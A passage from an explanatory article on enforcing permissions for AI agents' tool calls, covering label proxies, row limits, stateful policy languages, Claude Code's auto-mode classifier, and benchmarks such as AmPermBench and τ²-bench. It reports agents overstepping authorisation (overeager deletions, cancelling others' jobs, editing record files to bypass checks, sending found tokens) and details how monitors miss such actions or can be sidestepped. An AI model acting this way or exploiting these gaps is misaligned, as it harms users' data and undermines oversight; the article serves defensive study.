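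Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Referral helped only a little because most of the model's mistakes had high confidence scores. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

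The proxy stores its labels, so a wrong label applies every time an agent calls the tool. If the 14% rate applied to a company with 50 deletion tools, a rule against deletion would never stop seven of them. But a person could correct those labels once, and reviewing a list of tools in advance takes far less attention than answering prompts all day. Yan concludes that the labeller isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. Yan did not test it against descriptions written to mislead it.

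Even a perfect label doesn't help much with a general tool such as `run_sql`, which can both read and delete data. A rule against deletion would either block harmless queries or, if the tool were labelled read-only, allow destructive ones. Narrower tools, such as separate ones for reading and deleting, allow better rules.

### WriteGuard at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's WriteGuard is a working example of a proxy with hand-assigned labels. The company built it for its own staff and now offers it to customers in a private beta. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain how it works but don't report how many harmful calls it has stopped.

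Each tool has an on/off switch and one of four risk tiers:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Read only | Read a proposed code change |
| Minimal impact | Mark a notification as read |
| Contained write | Add a comment or update a ticket |
| Critical | Merge code, start a production deployment or delete records in bulk |

Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe how WriteGuard handles three calls to GitLab, where Cloudflare keeps code. When an agent asks to read a proposed change, WriteGuard forwards the request unaltered. When an agent posts a comment, WriteGuard adds a note saying that an agent wrote it and logs the call. An agent helping with a review might also try to merge the change, which usually starts a deployment at Cloudflare. The company requires a person to merge changes, so it has turned off the merge tool for agents. WriteGuard blocks the call before any of the tool's code runs and logs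 the attempt.

Cloudflare's agents act under their users' own accounts. The company decided against separate accounts for agents because they would have required managing a second set of permissions and made it less clear which employee was responsible. WriteGuard records the client and session along with the employee's name. If an employee closes some tickets by hand while their agent closes thousands of others, Cloudflare can use these records to work out which ones to reopen.

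It is less clear that WriteGuard would have stopped Joe's agent. Updating a single ticket is a contained write, which is normally allowed, and Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe no limit on how many an agent can make. WriteGuard classes bulk deletion as critical, but it would class each of a thousand separate updates as a contained write. The controls they describe would make the damage easier to trace and repair, but to prevent it, the proxy would also need to limit the number of writes.

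### A limit of 500 rows

Suppose a user at the company with the customer database asks an agent to remove "old test customers", meaning the 240 records that the company's own testers created. The agent searches for email addresses containing "test" and finds 9,600 customers. These include the 240 test records, but also thousands of real people, including everyone with an address at `greatestates.example`. The policy allows a call to delete up to 500 rows.

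If the agent sends one call with this filter, the proxy counts 9,600 matching rows and holds the call for review. The reviewer sees the count and has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

The agent could instead fetch the list of 9,600 customers and delete them one at a time. Each call would match one row, well below the limit of 500, so the proxy would forward all 9,600 calls. The agent might do this without trying to evade the limit, because programs often loop over lists and some services can delete only one record per request.

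A running total closes this gap. If *r*ₙ is the number of rows that call *n* would delete, the original rule checks only that *r*ₙ ≤ 500, while the new rule checks that *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ 500. The proxy forwards the first 500 single-row deletions and refuses the 501st, but by then 500 customer records have been deleted. The test records make up 2.5% of the 9,600, so if the agent deletes records in no particular order, about 12 of the 500 deletions would be ones the user wanted and about 488 would be mistakes.

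| What the agent sends | Limit per call | Running total | Customers wrongly deleted with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call matching the right 240 | Forwards it | Forwards it | 0 |
| One call matching 9,600 | Holds it | Holds it | 0, unless the reviewer approves |
| 9,600 calls matching one customer each | Forwards all of them | Refuses from the 501st | About 488 |
| One call matching the wrong 240 | Forwards it | Forwards it | 240 |

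No limit would help with the last case, because any limit that allows the agent to delete the right 240 customers also allows it to delete a different 240. To tell the two deletions apart, the proxy would need a policy written for that task, specifying which customers the user had authorised the agent to delete.

The company also has to decide what the total covers. With a separate total for each session, a user with agents in three sessions could lose 1,500 customer records. With one total for each user, a legitimate cleanup in the morning could block another in the afternoon. The count can also be too low. If deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders, a call that matches 240 customers might remove thousands of other rows, which the proxy will miss unless it counts them separately.

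### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar can't express a running total, because it evaluates each request without regard to what happened before. In August, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with stateful rules, which take earlier calls into account. A rule can check whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values were involved, or what the values add up to. Existing Cedar policies remain valid.

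Agents often send several calls at once, which can let them exceed a limit that relies on a running total. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the proxy checks each one, so it allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word in the policy, so that it adds up requested transfers instead, makes the proxy refuse the third. Parallel deletions could exceed a row limit in the same way.

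A stateful proxy has to store a history of calls, and its decisions may slow down as the history grows. Someone has to make sure that the timestamps are right, that nobody can forge an entry, and that one customer's history never affects another's. Cedar's mathematical analysis also doesn't work on policies that use the new rules, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

FORGE uses a richer history than a list of calls. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever an earlier event may have influenced a later one. Palumbo and colleagues write its rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. One of their examples is:

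```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

FORGE refuses an action if it calls a protected API and the history contains no approval for it. Before deciding, FORGE finds the message that led to the action and waits until the graph contains everything that came before that message, so a slow update can't leave out a relevant event. FORGE then adds facts about the action and the caller's identity and applies the rules. A single refusal overrides any number of permissions, and a default applies if no rule covers the action.

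In a test with GitHub Copilot's coding agent, the policy required a security scan before the agent could publish code. The agent wrote a database query with a serious vulnerability and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt and instructed the agent to run the scan, which found the flaw. The agent then fixed the code, passed the scan and published. Scanning first and editing afterwards wouldn't have satisfied the rule, because a scan counts only for edits that precede it in the graph. A similar rule could require a completed backup of a table before any deletion from it.

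The same policy also keeps a running total of changed lines, and FORGE blocks further edits once the agent has changed more than 1,000 lines without a scan. The total includes only past edits, so the rule would not stop a single 5,000-line edit if there were no unscanned changes before it. This does little harm with code because the agent must still scan it before publishing. A limit on deletions has to count the call under review too, or it would allow the single call that matched 9,600 customers.

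FORGE is only partly a proxy as defined here. A separate program evaluates the policy, but code added inside the agent's software intercepts the calls and sends them to that program. FORGE therefore misses any action that uses neither the usual tool functions nor the standard web libraries. In the Copilot test, FORGE recognised an attempt to publish by finding `git push` in the text of a shell command, so a script that ran the same command under another name might have escaped the rule.

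### Commands that hide their effects

A monitor gets better information about a shell command by observing what it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Tether translates these into a small set of actions, such as reading, copying, deleting or uploading a file. Meanwhile, a local proxy holds outgoing network requests. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

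This removes the weakness of rules based on wording. `rm`, Python's `os.remove` and a cleanup step in a Makefile all remove files through the operating system, so Tether reports a deletion in each case, and a rule that protects a folder applies to all three. The Caper system described earlier also runs commands in isolation before approving them, but it uses a language model to decide, whereas Tether applies fixed rules.

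Tether is also stateful. Suppose an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but not a confidential inventory. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. The agent then copies the inventory over the report, and Tether transfers the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files.

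System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not which data went where. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether assumes that data from the first may have ended up in the second. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false blocks. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files even if the agent doesn't need them, and Tether may then restrict what the agent does next. On recorded runs that Tether could fully trace, it stopped all 344 attacks and 4.7% of the harmless runs.

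Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify properties of the policy language. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule can never override an existing refusal. The proofs don't cover the step that turns system calls into actions, which the team tested with generated programs and an agent instructed to break in. They found and fixed errors in that step, including missed hard links, which give one file a second name. The operating system, the recorder and the network proxy also have to work correctly, and together they are large and complex.

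Tether can't track data once it leaves the machine. It doesn't interpret database queries, so its only safe option is to block all connections to the database. Limits on the number of actions are still future work. Tether could stop an agent's script from emptying the project folder, but it couldn't distinguish a query that deletes 240 customers from one that deletes 9,600. A company whose agents work with both files and databases would need something like Tether on the developer's machine and a row-counting proxy in front of the database.

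## How a check decides what the user authorised

A proxy that counts rows can't distinguish the right 240 customers from the wrong 240, because that depends on what the user asked for. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, illustrate the problem with a tool called `send_money`. An agent needs this tool when the user asks for a refund, but should never call it when the user asks for a summary of an inbox. If a fixed rule allows the tool, an attacker who hijacks the agent during the summary can steal money, but if the rule forbids it, the agent can't make the refund. Deletions raise the same problem, because removing every branch older than a year may be what one developer wants and a disaster for another in the same repository.

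A check can better judge what the user authorised if it has information about the task. A model can compare each action with the conversation while the agent works. A model can also turn the request into a policy before the agent starts, for ordinary code to enforce. Or the check can hold the action and ask a person whether the user authorised it.

### A model that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode compares actions with the conversation. Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately, as do calls that match the user's own narrow "allow" rules. Edits inside the project directory also run without review, because Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file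 operations elsewhere on the machine. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that would let arbitrary code run, such as a rule for all Python programs, because they could let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first reads the transcript and outputs a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to err towards blocking. Most calls pass at this stage, so the check is fast and uses little compute. If the output is "block", the classifier reads the same transcript again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict.

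The check's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on reading consent. Anything the agent chose by itself is treated as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this guidance, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes tool results because they are the main way an attacker's text gets in. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript became harder to read. When Anthropic showed it tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager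 actions of any combination tested but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Under this restriction, if the user never mentioned job `abc123`, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a query from one it invented. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier selected facts. By August, it had access to the repository's current state before classifying a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work.

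### Forty false alarms for four catches

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

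The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder to spot, the real miss rate is higher.

When harmful calls are rare, even a false-block rate under half a percent can mean that most blocked calls are harmless. Suppose that 5 calls in every 10,000 are harmful, which is close to the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra's turns. The classifier stops about 4 of them (5 × 0.83 ≈ 4.2) and also blocks about 40 harmless calls (9,995 × 0.004 ≈ 40), so roughly ten of every eleven blocked calls are harmless.

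Stage one alone would block about 850 harmless calls in the same 10,000. The second stage allows about 810 of these but also lets through roughly one extra harmful call in every 20,000. That tradeoff looks good for routine work but poor for a production database.

The ratio is also a good reason to send a block back to the agent rather than straight to the user. If every block produced a confirmation prompt, the user would answer about ten false alarms for each real one and would soon learn to approve them all. In auto mode, the agent instead receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false block, the agent usually just has to try once more, and the system asks the user only after repeated blocks.

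In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but then accepted something in the conversation as permission without checking that it covered the action. The user who said "clean up the PR" had approved some kind of tidying, but not a force-push. Anthropic reports that it has found no change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

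*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agent defences leave open, provides further evidence that the classifier gives weight to the user's words. Its experiments needed the agent to propose particular calls, so the instruction to make each call went into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. When the same instruction appeared in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is reasonable if the user meant the instruction, but it does little to protect a user who typed the wrong name.

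In real use, auto mode seems to do at least as well as the prompts it replaced. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. People chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production.

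### AmPermBench's ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), gave a far worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues, several of whom later built UnderSpecBench, ran auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. Each request comes with a list of the objects the agent may touch. For example, given "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent may cancel one job but not others with similar names.

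Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of the 142 that affected an object outside the permitted list, auto mode allowed 115, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8 to 87.4%). It also blocked 19.8% of the legitimate actions. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no checks.

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from the tier that skips the classifier. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited those records directly. Auto mode treated this as routine editing, so all 51 harmful edits ran. A project that holds real configuration or infrastructure files would have the same weakness, and version control would help little if another program acted on the edited file immediately.

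The classifier still missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that it did review (70.3%), so file edits don't explain the whole difference between the two rates. Ji and colleagues attribute the rest to the workload and say that the rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's 52 actions come from everyday sessions and were conspicuous enough for someone to object. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden objects side by side, so a harmful command differs from a correct one only in the name of the object. The classifier did somewhat better on broad requests than on requests for a single named object, although the mix of tasks accounts for some of that. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to the size of an operation and doesn't check whether the user authorised that particular target.

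The problem persisted in newer products. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the benchmark with three harnesses that use a model to approve actions (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Harness | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
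| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker reviewed its own agent's actions, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. But none of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so their verdicts on these requests gave little detectable indication of what the user had permitted.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues re-sent the same actions to a more capable checker from the same company, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Misses fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, the switch raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

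The high miss rates arise mostly because the checkers were never given the rules they failed to apply. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In AmPermBench's broadest wording, for instance, the user asks the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" rather than "my" stale jobs, but the answer key still covers only the user's own jobs. If a checker approves cancelling a colleague's stale job, that counts as a miss, even though nobody had mentioned ownership. The answer key is reasonable, since the colleague would object, but the miss rates are weaker evidence about how well the checkers apply a rule they know.

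### A policy written for each task

Sapien, which Google researchers and a co-author at the University of Massachusetts Amherst described in October 2026, sets the agent's permissions before it starts work. A model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task. The model sees no web pages, emails or other outside content while writing the policy, so an attacker cannot influence it. Code then checks every tool call against the policy.

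For a user who asks an agent to delete the branches that are already merged, a policy in Sapien's notation might be:

```
list_branches@found . delete_branch(name=PREDICATE(is_merged))+

def is_merged(name):
    return any(b["name"] == name and b["merged"]
               for b in found.result)
```

The dot means "then", so the agent must list the branches before it deletes any. `@found` saves the list. The plus sign allows one or more deletions, each of which must name a branch that the list marks as merged. Sapien refuses every other tool call. This policy is stateful, like a limit on a running total.

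For some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the work isn't known in advance. In this example, the policy initially allows the agent only to fetch the list, and Sapien generates the remaining rules from its contents. Where code can't test a condition, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document, the policy can use a model's answer to a narrow yes-or-no question. A wrong answer can't permit anything that the rest of the policy forbids.

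Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent, then looking for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks involving email, travel, Slack and banking, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A plain list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83 to 87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks take longer and where the attacks mostly misuse tools that the task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks there, while the list of tools ruled out 32.4%.

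Agents completed almost as many tasks under these policies as without them. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, and on Toolathlon the success rate stayed within 4%. Toolathlon tasks took about 24% longer on average, mostly because the model needed time to write the policy. Some failures came from rules that were too exact. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

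Coding agents would probably benefit less, because they rely on general tools, which are as hard to constrain with Sapien's policies as with a proxy's. Tiffany and colleagues disabled the tool for running arbitrary Python before the Toolathlon tests and required policies to restrict which shell commands an agent could use. The same restrictions would make a coding agent much less useful.

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts general rules in advance from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past failures. A program called a solver then tests each draft by searching systematically for a case that satisfies the rules but breaks a stated safety property, and administrators confirm the final set. When a task begins, ActGov also restricts the agent to the tools and resources that the task needs. For each call, a model extracts facts that have only a few possible values,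 such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and code makes the decision.

ActGov reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero with all four models tested. This doesn't show that it is safer than Sapien, because the two tests measure different things. Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with real models, where only 3 to 7% of attacks succeeded even without a defence. Sapien's figures are based on the assumption that the agent is already following the attacker's instructions.

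ActGov also reduced task completion more. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the success rate on AgentDojo without attacks fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, it fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues reused the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, it dropped to 10.0%. The reused rules failed safely, but they blocked nearly all of the unfamiliar tasks.

Simpler ways of predicting permissions also tend to withhold something the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that a small classifier trained for the purpose withheld at least one required permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%. If an agent can't finish one in every five or ten tasks, its user will be tempted to switch the check off.

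The security tests for Sapien and ActGov all involve an attacker, and none includes an honest user who doesn't specify the target. A policy derived from such a request has the same gap. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague prompt leads Sapien to write a wide policy that may permit harmful calls. If a user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox contains two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either. If a user names the wrong file to delete, the policy treats its deletion as authorised. For "clean up old branches", the model that writes the policy would have to replace `is_merged` with its own definition of "old", guessing in place of the agent, or allow the agent to delete any branch.

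### Sending the question back to a person

Tiffany and colleagues propose that a later version of Sapien could recognise such requests and ask the user to clarify them before it writes a policy. ActGov already has a class of rules for calls where the match between the intended and actual target is weak, or where the origin of an argument is uncertain. These rules can require a further condition, such as the user's approval, before the call runs. Such a rule would suit the case of the agent that chose a job because its name was similar.

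*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a check that runs only before calls that change something. Code first tests whatever the tool records can establish. A separate model then estimates the answers to fixed questions, such as whether the user requested the action. JevAct returns a doubtful call to the agent with advice to correct it, ask the user for missing information or explain why it can't comply.

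One instruction used in preparing these questions is to treat a condition as unsettled if nobody has discussed it. Without that instruction, a telephone-support checklist counted "the user is not travelling" as true merely because travel had never come up; adding it produced a checklist that has the agent ask. If a user makes a vague request to delete "old" branches, a check that followed the same rule would treat the meaning of "old" as unknown until the user defined it.

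JevAct's settings are too lenient to protect a database. JevAct objects based on the model's output only when the estimated probability of a "yes" is 5% or lower, so a plausible guess at the user's meaning would pass. The agent also gets at most two chances to revise a call, and the next call then runs unchecked. This limit prevents endless loops, but for an irreversible deletion the check should end by refusing the call or asking the user to confirm.

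The airline tasks are the most relevant here because they test whether changes to bookings follow company policy. With JevAct, four of the six models became more consistent on these tasks and two became less consistent. Improvements were larger in telephone support, but a check against giving up too early may explain most of them.

Asking the user helps only if the check can apply the answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs. Each of its 50 scenarios presents one operation, with identical arguments, in four contexts, two that authorise it and two that do not. For instance, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A guardrail that always allows refunds, or always blocks them, gets half the cases wrong. Three security experts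 labelled every context.

Jing and colleagues tested eight guardrails on 160 of these cases, half of them authorised. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with reasoning turned on, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model built to apply written policies, got all 160 right. Three others each wrongly approved 6 to 17 operations and wrongly refused 8 to 15. Nemotron approved 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content included for comparison, approved 72, because it has little to detect in an operation like a refund.

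A harder set used 1,215 requests written for two access-control systems, one of them Cedar, where permission can depend on a chain of relationships. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly and Safeguard 84.2%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B judged 69.4% correctly and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. So some models can follow stated permissions very reliably, but an organisation can't assume its chosen guardrail will.

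A guardrail can block many actions simply because it is broken. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, its output was unusable in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. Each failure blocked the operation, so counting blocked actions made the guardrail look strict when it had reached no decision. Adding a second reviewer can also block legitimate requests. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the access-control requests. Requiring Safeguard's approval as well prevented that error, but it also rejected 171 legitimate requests that Qwen3.5-27B had accepted.

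Each case in AuthorizationPairs is a single decision, with all the evidence of permission supplied. But in a long session, an agent may have an approval from an hour earlier that covers only some of its later actions. Anthropic found that most of its classifier's misses occurred in this situation.

### Targets that nobody stated

Two developers with identical repositories might both type "clean up old branches", one meaning merged local branches and the other meaning every branch untouched for a year, including those on the server. In both cases, the agent proposes to delete the old remote branches. A check that receives only the request, the repository and the proposed command has the same input both times. If the check is consistent, it gives both developers the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them, however capable its model is.

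A record such as a job's owner can supply a missing detail, but the check also needs the rule that makes the record relevant. For example, another person's ownership of a file is a reason to refuse its deletion only if the task is limited to the user's own files. Yang and colleagues tested records and rules separately by resubmitting recorded actions to nine models under a common procedure, adding either more information about the objects or a statement of what the user permitted. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions. Adding the outputs of earlier tools did not lower that figure (62%), nor did also adding each object's current owner and status (59%).

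A statement of scope made a large difference. Yang and colleagues had each harness's own checker judge the recorded actions again, with and without such a statement. Each statement named the permitted environment, owner and software component but didn't list individual objects. For example, one limited a cleanup to Alex's files for the authentication component in the development environment.

| Harness | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
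|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, falling to 8% | 42%, falling to 2% |
| Codex | 92%, falling to 20–26% | 10%, falling to 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, falling to 20% | 29%, falling to 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which would not have happened if the checker had only become stricter or more lenient. Once the models had the rule, information about the objects became useful. In the common procedure, the statement alone cut misses to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut them to 2%. Tool outputs helped most when a command cancelled a job by its number, since the number doesn't reveal the owner. The miss rate on those commands was 60% with the statement alone and 4% when the models could also read the earlier query.

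Hiding tool results from the classifier, as auto mode does, therefore has a drawback that appears only when the user's instructions are clear. A harness could reduce it by looking up who owns each target and passing the classifier only that fact, rather than everything the agent reads, much as Claude Code now does with the state of a repository.

Some errors remained even when a checker recognised that the user had not authorised an action. Codex's checker rates both authorisation and risk. With the statement in place, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect small or reversible. Such an action can still cancel somebody else's job, so a clear limit from the user ought to override a low estimate of harm.

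The statements helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope written into the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, largely because it kept attempting writes that its harness denied.

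Yang and colleagues took the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget conditions or get them wrong, and the study didn't test what happens then. An organisation can supply some of the missing conditions in a standing policy, for example that agents may delete only what their own user created. It can't define in advance what each developer will mean by "old", so the agent or the check has to prompt the developer to define it before the deletion runs.

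## What enforcement achieved in tests, what it costs and what it misses

A program can enforce many rules without interpreting anyone's intent, though no check can work out what a developer means by "old". For example, whether an airline passenger may cancel a booking depends on the fare, the dates and the insurance. These are all in the airline's database, so a program can look them up and refuse every forbidden cancellation. In tests, enforcing such rules has prevented harm and helped agents finish their tasks.

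### Four checks on an airline's booking system

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) placed four checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools for the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool, for instance, cancels any booking that exists. Railway's API was similarly permissive when it deleted PocketOS's volume. When the small model gpt-4o-mini did the tasks without gates, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

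Each gate is a short piece of ordinary code that enforces one rule. Before a tool changes a record, the gate reads the relevant data and checks the proposed call against its rule. If the call breaks the rule, the tool does not run and the agent receives the reason. To audit the gates, Reddy and colleagues pooled the blocked calls from several runs and counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution does not make that call.

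| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in the session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Mispricing free bags, or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

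With all four gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts (95% interval for the gain: 4.0 to 21.2 points). A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain, 12.3 points. Most of the improvement came in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something at least once. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts in 26% of tasks with the gates and 8% without them.

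Blocking an action can complete a task because the benchmark judges the final state of the database. If a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy protects, the booking should survive. Once the agent cancels it, the task has failed whatever the agent does next, but if a gate stops the cancellation, the agent can still explain the policy or offer a permitted change. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents without gates solved it at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with gates solved it all 16 times because the gate relied on the booking record rather than the customer's story.

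Agents don't always recover after being blocked. In another task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the policy, as the benchmark's retail tools do. With gates, success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, but a bug in the retail gates also blocked some legitimate retries.

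Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the airline gain to the cancellation gate, but that is less certain than the gate's perfect record suggests. When they removed it from a set of five candidate gates, success fell by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them, and didn't test whether a more forceful instruction to the model would have worked as well.

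The gain was similar with a stronger model. GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. Palumbo and colleagues ran the airline tasks with FORGE and three models of about the same age. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5. Two teams using different software found that enforcement helped on this benchmark. Today's models probably break the airline's rules less often, so a gate would have fewer violations to correct.

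### A rules file beside an enforced gate

Many teams write their rules for coding agents in a text file at the top of the project. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares such a file with a gate that stood between the agent and a simulated service and refused a fixed list of requests. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on small projects that gave them a reason to break a rule. In one set, the approved route refused the agent's request, but a forbidden route would have completed the job. In another, the agent's credential didn't work, but a more powerful one was in a nearby file and the documentation described a destructive shortcut. In a third, planted text told the agent to send its access token to another address. Dhuri switched off confirmation prompts in all the tests.

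Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 steps they took behind the gate, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five steps involved OpenCode, three without the rules file and two with it. Dhuri counted an attempt only when the gate denied a request on its list, so the blocking rate had to be 100%. The low number of attempts is more informative, though the sample is small.

The experiment can't show whether the file changed what agents did at these boundaries. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the file, both behind the gate and without it, but a script error put all of those runs behind the gate. Each condition also had only 15 runs per boundary, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance, so Dhuri reached no verdict on any of the hypotheses about boundaries. The only runs without a gate used a neutral file of similar length. In 7 of those 45 runs,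 the forbidden request reached the service, and the service refused it in three of the seven. No agent destroyed any data.

Two side results help show how far a team can rely on a file. One line of the file was an instruction to use a special key for any operation that a program might retry. In a separate set of ordinary coding tasks, Codex CLI followed this instruction where the task hadn't called for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the three other agents that read the same line changed by less than 2.5 points. The second result supports using the file. Without it, OpenCode sent a token it had found to the service in all five runs. With it, OpenCode tried to do so only once in five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

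A rules file may therefore help, but its effect depends on how each model interprets it. The gate handles a given request the same way whichever model sends it. But Dhuri acknowledges that the gate worked because someone could list the forbidden requests in advance.

### Added delay

Evaluating a rule takes little time. FORGE's median was under a millisecond, and the proxy described in *SchemaCaps* (2026) added 0.47 milliseconds to each call. Passing the call between programs and recording the decision takes longer. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) timed one policy service from four positions on a laptop. The median time was 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's own code, 43.9 in a hook that a harness runs before each tool call, 54.7 in a network proxy and 91.8 in a gateway for MCP tools.

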